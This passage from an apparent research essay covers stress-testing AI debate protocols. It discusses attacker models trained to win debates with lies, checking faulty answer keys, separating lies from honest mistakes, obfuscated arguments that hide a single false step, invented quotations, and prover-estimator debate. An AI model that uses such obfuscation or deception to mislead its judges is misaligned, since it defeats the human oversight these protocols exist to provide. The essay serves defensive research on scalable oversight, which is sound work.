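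A formal proof checker such as Lean is far stricter, but a rejected proof doesn't show that the theorem is false. The debaters should argue about whether the proof is valid, because that is all the checker can test. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, since a valid proof of the wrong statement would pass.

Hidden source texts work well for checking quotations. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, for example, a reviewer with the whole story can see what the debaters' quotations left out. Whether the quoted passage supports an answer may still be a matter of interpretation.

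Experts can examine the reasoning itself, but they may disagree about what the question means. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this in 2020 when they tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. They appointed a "question-definer" to rule on what a problem meant without seeing the debate. A tester could do the same to keep the attacker's arguments from influencing the ruling.

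### Why wrong labels collect among the attacker's wins

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions. On those questions, the attacker can defend a true answer that the key marks as false, which gives it the easier side of the debate. The figures are invented.

| Answer key | Questions | Recorded lies | Real lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Right | 970 | 33 | 33 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 33 |

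The 3% of answer keys that are wrong account for 27 of the 60 recorded lies (45%). The attacker appears to succeed on 6% of questions, but its success rate on questions with correct keys is 3.4%.

More generally, let e be the share of keys that are wrong, w the attacker's win rate on those questions and l its rate of real lies on the rest. The spurious share of its recorded lies is

ew / (ew + (1 − e)l)

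The spurious share of recorded lies rises as the frozen debater improves. If more training cuts l from 3.4% to 0.5% and nothing else changes, about 85% of the recorded lies will be spurious. A label error rate that has little effect on tests of a weak debater can therefore produce most of the recorded lies in tests of a strong one.

Optimizing the attacker makes wrong answer keys a bigger problem. If a four-option question has a wrong key, one of the three options marked false is actually true. An opponent assigned one of those three at random would get the true one on about 10 of the 30 questions. An attacker that chooses its own answer could find it on nearly all of them, and rewarding it for contradicting the key encourages this.

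When choosing questions for debates on code, logic and mathematics in 2026, Elasky and colleagues found that machine-made labels were often wrong. They heavily repaired the labels of IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, and dropped BigCodeBench, APPS and Omni-MATH because of poor answer quality. They also left out ZebraLogic, Knights and Knaves, HumanEval+ and the first ARC-AGI set, because their models already scored about as high as the accuracy of the labels allowed. Attack results on such a set would be especially misleading, since many of the remaining disagreements with the answer key would be errors in the key.

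Rechecking the 60 recorded lies takes much less work than rechecking all 1,000 keys. Checking only some of the 60 leaves a lot of uncertainty. If an expert examined 20 and found 9 spurious, a 95% confidence interval for the spurious share would run from about 23% to 68%.

The reviewer should solve each question before reading the debate, because the attacker has trained to make these particular answers convincing. The tester should also mix in questions that the attacker lost, so that the reviewer doesn't expect every answer key to be wrong. Wrong keys can also hide real lies, because if the attacker persuades the judge of a false answer that the key marks as correct, the win is counted as honest. The reviewer should therefore check a sample of the wins counted as honest too.

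### Telling a lie from a mistake

A successful lie, as defined earlier, requires only that the judge reach a false verdict, so the attacker may have believed what it said. The tester can check by asking the attacker the same question, worded several ways, in a new conversation with no opponent, no assigned role and nothing to win.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests honesty in language models, uses a similar method. It measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with the belief the model expresses when asked separately, and accuracy by comparing that belief with ground truth. It also checks that the model holds the belief consistently, because a model that changes its answer each time has no clear belief to contradict.

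When the attacker persuades the judge to accept an answer the key marks wrong, the tester can ask the attacker about that answer outside the debate. If the attacker consistently rejects it there, it probably lied. If the attacker consistently accepts it, it probably made an honest mistake, or the key is wrong. The tester can also ask the frozen debater. When both models independently contradict the key, the reviewer should check that question first. The tester shouldn't discard it automatically, because two models with similar training may share a misconception.

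Training that rewards the attacker for defending falsehoods may also lead it to defend them when asked plainly outside the debate. Asking a copy of the model from before this training avoids the problem, but the copy might not recognise an error that the attacker has learned to plant.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting deception in language models, defines a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes to be false. It concedes that it is hard to say in general what a model believes, and distinguishes cases where the transcript shows the belief from cases that depend on what the model learned in training. If the tester gave the attacker the correct answer before the debate, the transcript is enough to establish the belief. If the attacker chose a false answer on its own and its private reasoning doesn't explain why, the tester has to rely on questions asked outside the debate.

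The paper's definition leaves out statements that are true but misleading, such as a selective quotation. Such a statement may still lead the judge to accept a false answer, so counting knowing falsehoods can't replace checking the verdicts.

Honest mistakes should still count as successful lies, because debate training rewards them too. The tester should report them separately, though, since a mistake that both models made suggests a shared blind spot, while the frozen debater could probably learn to recognise the error in a copy's deliberate lie.

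### Diagnosing a win

For each real lie, the tester can ask four questions:

1. Would the judge have made the same mistake with no debate?
2. Did the frozen debater know that the claim was false?
3. Does a refutation exist that convinces the same judge?
4. Does the frozen debater learn that refutation when it trains against this attack?

To answer the first question, the tester shows the judge the claim several times without any arguments. This baseline differs from the no-opponent control, where the judge still reads the attacker's case. If the judge usually rejects the claim without arguments but accepts it after the debate, the debate misled the judge. If the judge already accepts the claim without arguments, the debater still had a chance to correct the judge, so either could be at fault.

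To explain why a lie won, a tester needs to know whether the frozen debater privately believed it. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic decided whether it agreed with the proposal before any speeches, which let the researchers measure its accuracy separately from the judge's. A tester can record the frozen debater's opinion in the same way. If the debater accepted the false claim, it had no reason to look for a refutation. If it rejected the claim but argued weakly, it failed to find or explain the flaw.

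The judge's verdict can depend heavily on the critic's opinion. For the larger pair of Qwen models in Elasky and colleagues' project, the judge's recall (the share of cases in a class that it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the difference may come from question difficulty, since critics are more likely to be wrong on hard questions.

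For the third question, an expert or another model writes replies to the attacker's argument, within the word limit and turn order of the original debate. The tester can vary how much help a model critic gets, telling one only that the claim is false, giving another the correct answer as well, and showing a third exactly where the flaw is. If the attacker normally speaks again after the critic, it should also get to answer these replies.

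A reply can change the verdict without being a good refutation. Critics in the Google DeepMind experiments swayed a weakened judge with invented quotations, and a critic that knows the answer could do the same. The reviewer should confirm that the reply identifies a real flaw. The tester should also have whoever wrote the reply attack some true claims. If the judge rejects those as readily as false ones, it is responding to the writer's persuasiveness rather than to real flaws.

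To answer the fourth question, the tester trains a copy of the frozen debater against this attacker and tests the copy on new questions. If the copy doesn't learn the refutation, the training may have been too short, or the copy may never have produced a good reply for training to reward. The tester should then show it some successful refutations and train it again before concluding that it can't learn.

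| Who can write a convincing refutation? | Does the debater learn it? | Likely reason the lie won |
|---|---|---|
| A critic told only that the claim is false | Yes | Undiscovered refutation |
| An expert, or a critic shown the flaw | No | The flaw is too hard for the debater to find, perhaps because the argument is too tangled |
| Nobody, though some replies explain the flaw clearly and correctly | No | Judge error |
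| Nobody, because no clear explanation fits in the turns allowed | No | The argument is too tangled for this format |

The table covers only the clearest patterns. A judge may also ignore one sound refutation but accept another, so the tester should try several before attributing the lie's success to the judge.

In the invented example above, suppose the debater can learn refutations for 18 of the 33 real lies. Another 9 still fool the judge after a clear and correct refutation, and the last 6 win because nobody can find the flaw. More debate training might remove up to 18 of the lies, but the other 15 would need a better judge or different rules.

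### Arguments too tangled to refute

Sometimes both debaters know that a claim is false, but neither can find the false step in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. The attacker breaks its argument into many plausible steps, and the critic can only tell the judge that one of them must be wrong.

Prime numbers give a simple example. Fast tests can show that a very large number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. An attacker that falsely claims such a number is prime can split the claim into two statements, that apart from 1 and itself the number has no factor below some point X, and that it has none above X. At least one of these statements is false, but finding out which could require factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly. When the critic picks one of the ranges, the attacker can split that range again.

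Barnes and Christiano also described a general construction in logic. Suppose the attacker wants to defend a false claim F. It picks an unrelated statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of the two claims is false. If A is false, the first is false, and if A is true, the second is false because F is false. The attacker can defend each claim by splitting it in a similar way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false. A critic that has to guess which half to follow in each round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim.

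The problem extends beyond logic and cryptography. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build arguments like this for every physics problem they were studying. A judge can't reject every complicated argument, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on many steps. The judge also can't believe every critic who says "there must be a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest critic could then defeat an honest proposer by saying the same.

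When a tester diagnoses why a lie won, a tangled argument can look like an undiscovered refutation. For example, anyone given the factors of a supposed prime can refute the claim that it is prime by multiplying them, so a short, convincing refutation exists even though neither debater could have found it. The tester should therefore compare a critic shown the flaw with one told only that the claim is false.

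The tester can also ask each model separately to identify the false step. If an argument has 20 steps and both models reject its conclusion but pick the false step only about 5% of the time, they do no better than chance. That is good evidence that the argument is too tangled for them to follow, though a stronger model might still find the flaw.

### What prover-estimator debate claims to fix

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the estimator, Bob, only has to assign probabilities to the subclaims of the prover, Alice, and doesn't have to find the false step. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a human judge can answer. Alice's reward depends on how wrong Bob's probability is, and she earns it only if she has the direction right.

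Bob can doubt Alice's whole argument without locating the error in it. Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little. If she breaks that subclaim into ten more and again can't find the flaw, Bob will be off by about one percentage point.

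The guarantees assume, among other things, that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and that the argument is stable. The paper measures stability with a number ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to flip that conclusion, so ρ is 4. If the claim instead requires all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. Many mathematical proofs are fragile in this way, and the paper suggests using a formal checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims.

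Bob may also need much more computation than Alice. In the proof, the amount he needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also guarantees only that he can resist a dishonest Alice on average over questions, so she may still win on some. The July 2026 version reports an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by the definition of stability, and corrects that definition.

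*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits for the same class of stable problems. In its protocol, Alice states whether each subclaim is true. Bob can either show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or examine a subclaim chosen at random, with probabilities set by a formula. In the drug example, if Alice is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of the studies she lists as supporting the drug don't support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of choosing a false subclaim. But if she says that only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single false subclaim could flip the result, so Bob can reject her argument as too fragile.

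Over d levels of argument, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that bound is 1 in 64, so a dishonest Alice could win up to 98% of single debates even if Bob follows the protocol. The tester would therefore have to repeat each debate. In about 190 repetitions, Bob would catch her at least once with 95% probability, while an honest Alice with stable arguments would never lose.

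Bob's strategy works against any Alice without adapting to her, which makes this protocol easier to test with a frozen debater. If an attacker beats the frozen Bob more often than the bound allows, either Bob isn't following the prescribed strategy or one of the theorem's assumptions has failed, for instance because the judge gave a wrong answer at the last step. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on these problems if it treats human judgment as something it can only query, so fragile arguments remain a problem.

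Training a model to follow such a strategy may be difficult. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used prover-estimator debate to train a prover and an estimator, both starting from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, on QuALITY questions about long passages. They report that the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, and that gradient-based training doesn't reliably find the equilibria in the theory.

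The experiment is weak evidence against the protocol, because the models were small and trained for at most 100 iterations. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities instead of rewarding it with the payoff in the theory. The truth labels for subclaims came from GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so some apparent failures could be label errors. Some debates in the untrained baseline received a perfect accuracy score because the estimator failed to give a valid probability.

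### Retraining and attacking again

If the frozen debater learns to refute an attack, the tester should run that attack again on new questions and check that the debater hasn't learned to object to everything.

The tester should then freeze the retrained debater and train a new attacker from scratch, because the debater may resist the old attack but still lose to a new one, as KataGo did. If the new attacker wins with the old lie in different words, the debater probably learned to recognise particular phrases. If the attacker needs a different kind of lie, the debater may have learned the refutation but still has other weaknesses. The tester also has to check and diagnose these new wins, because retraining may have removed the easily refuted lies and left mostly judge errors and tangled arguments.
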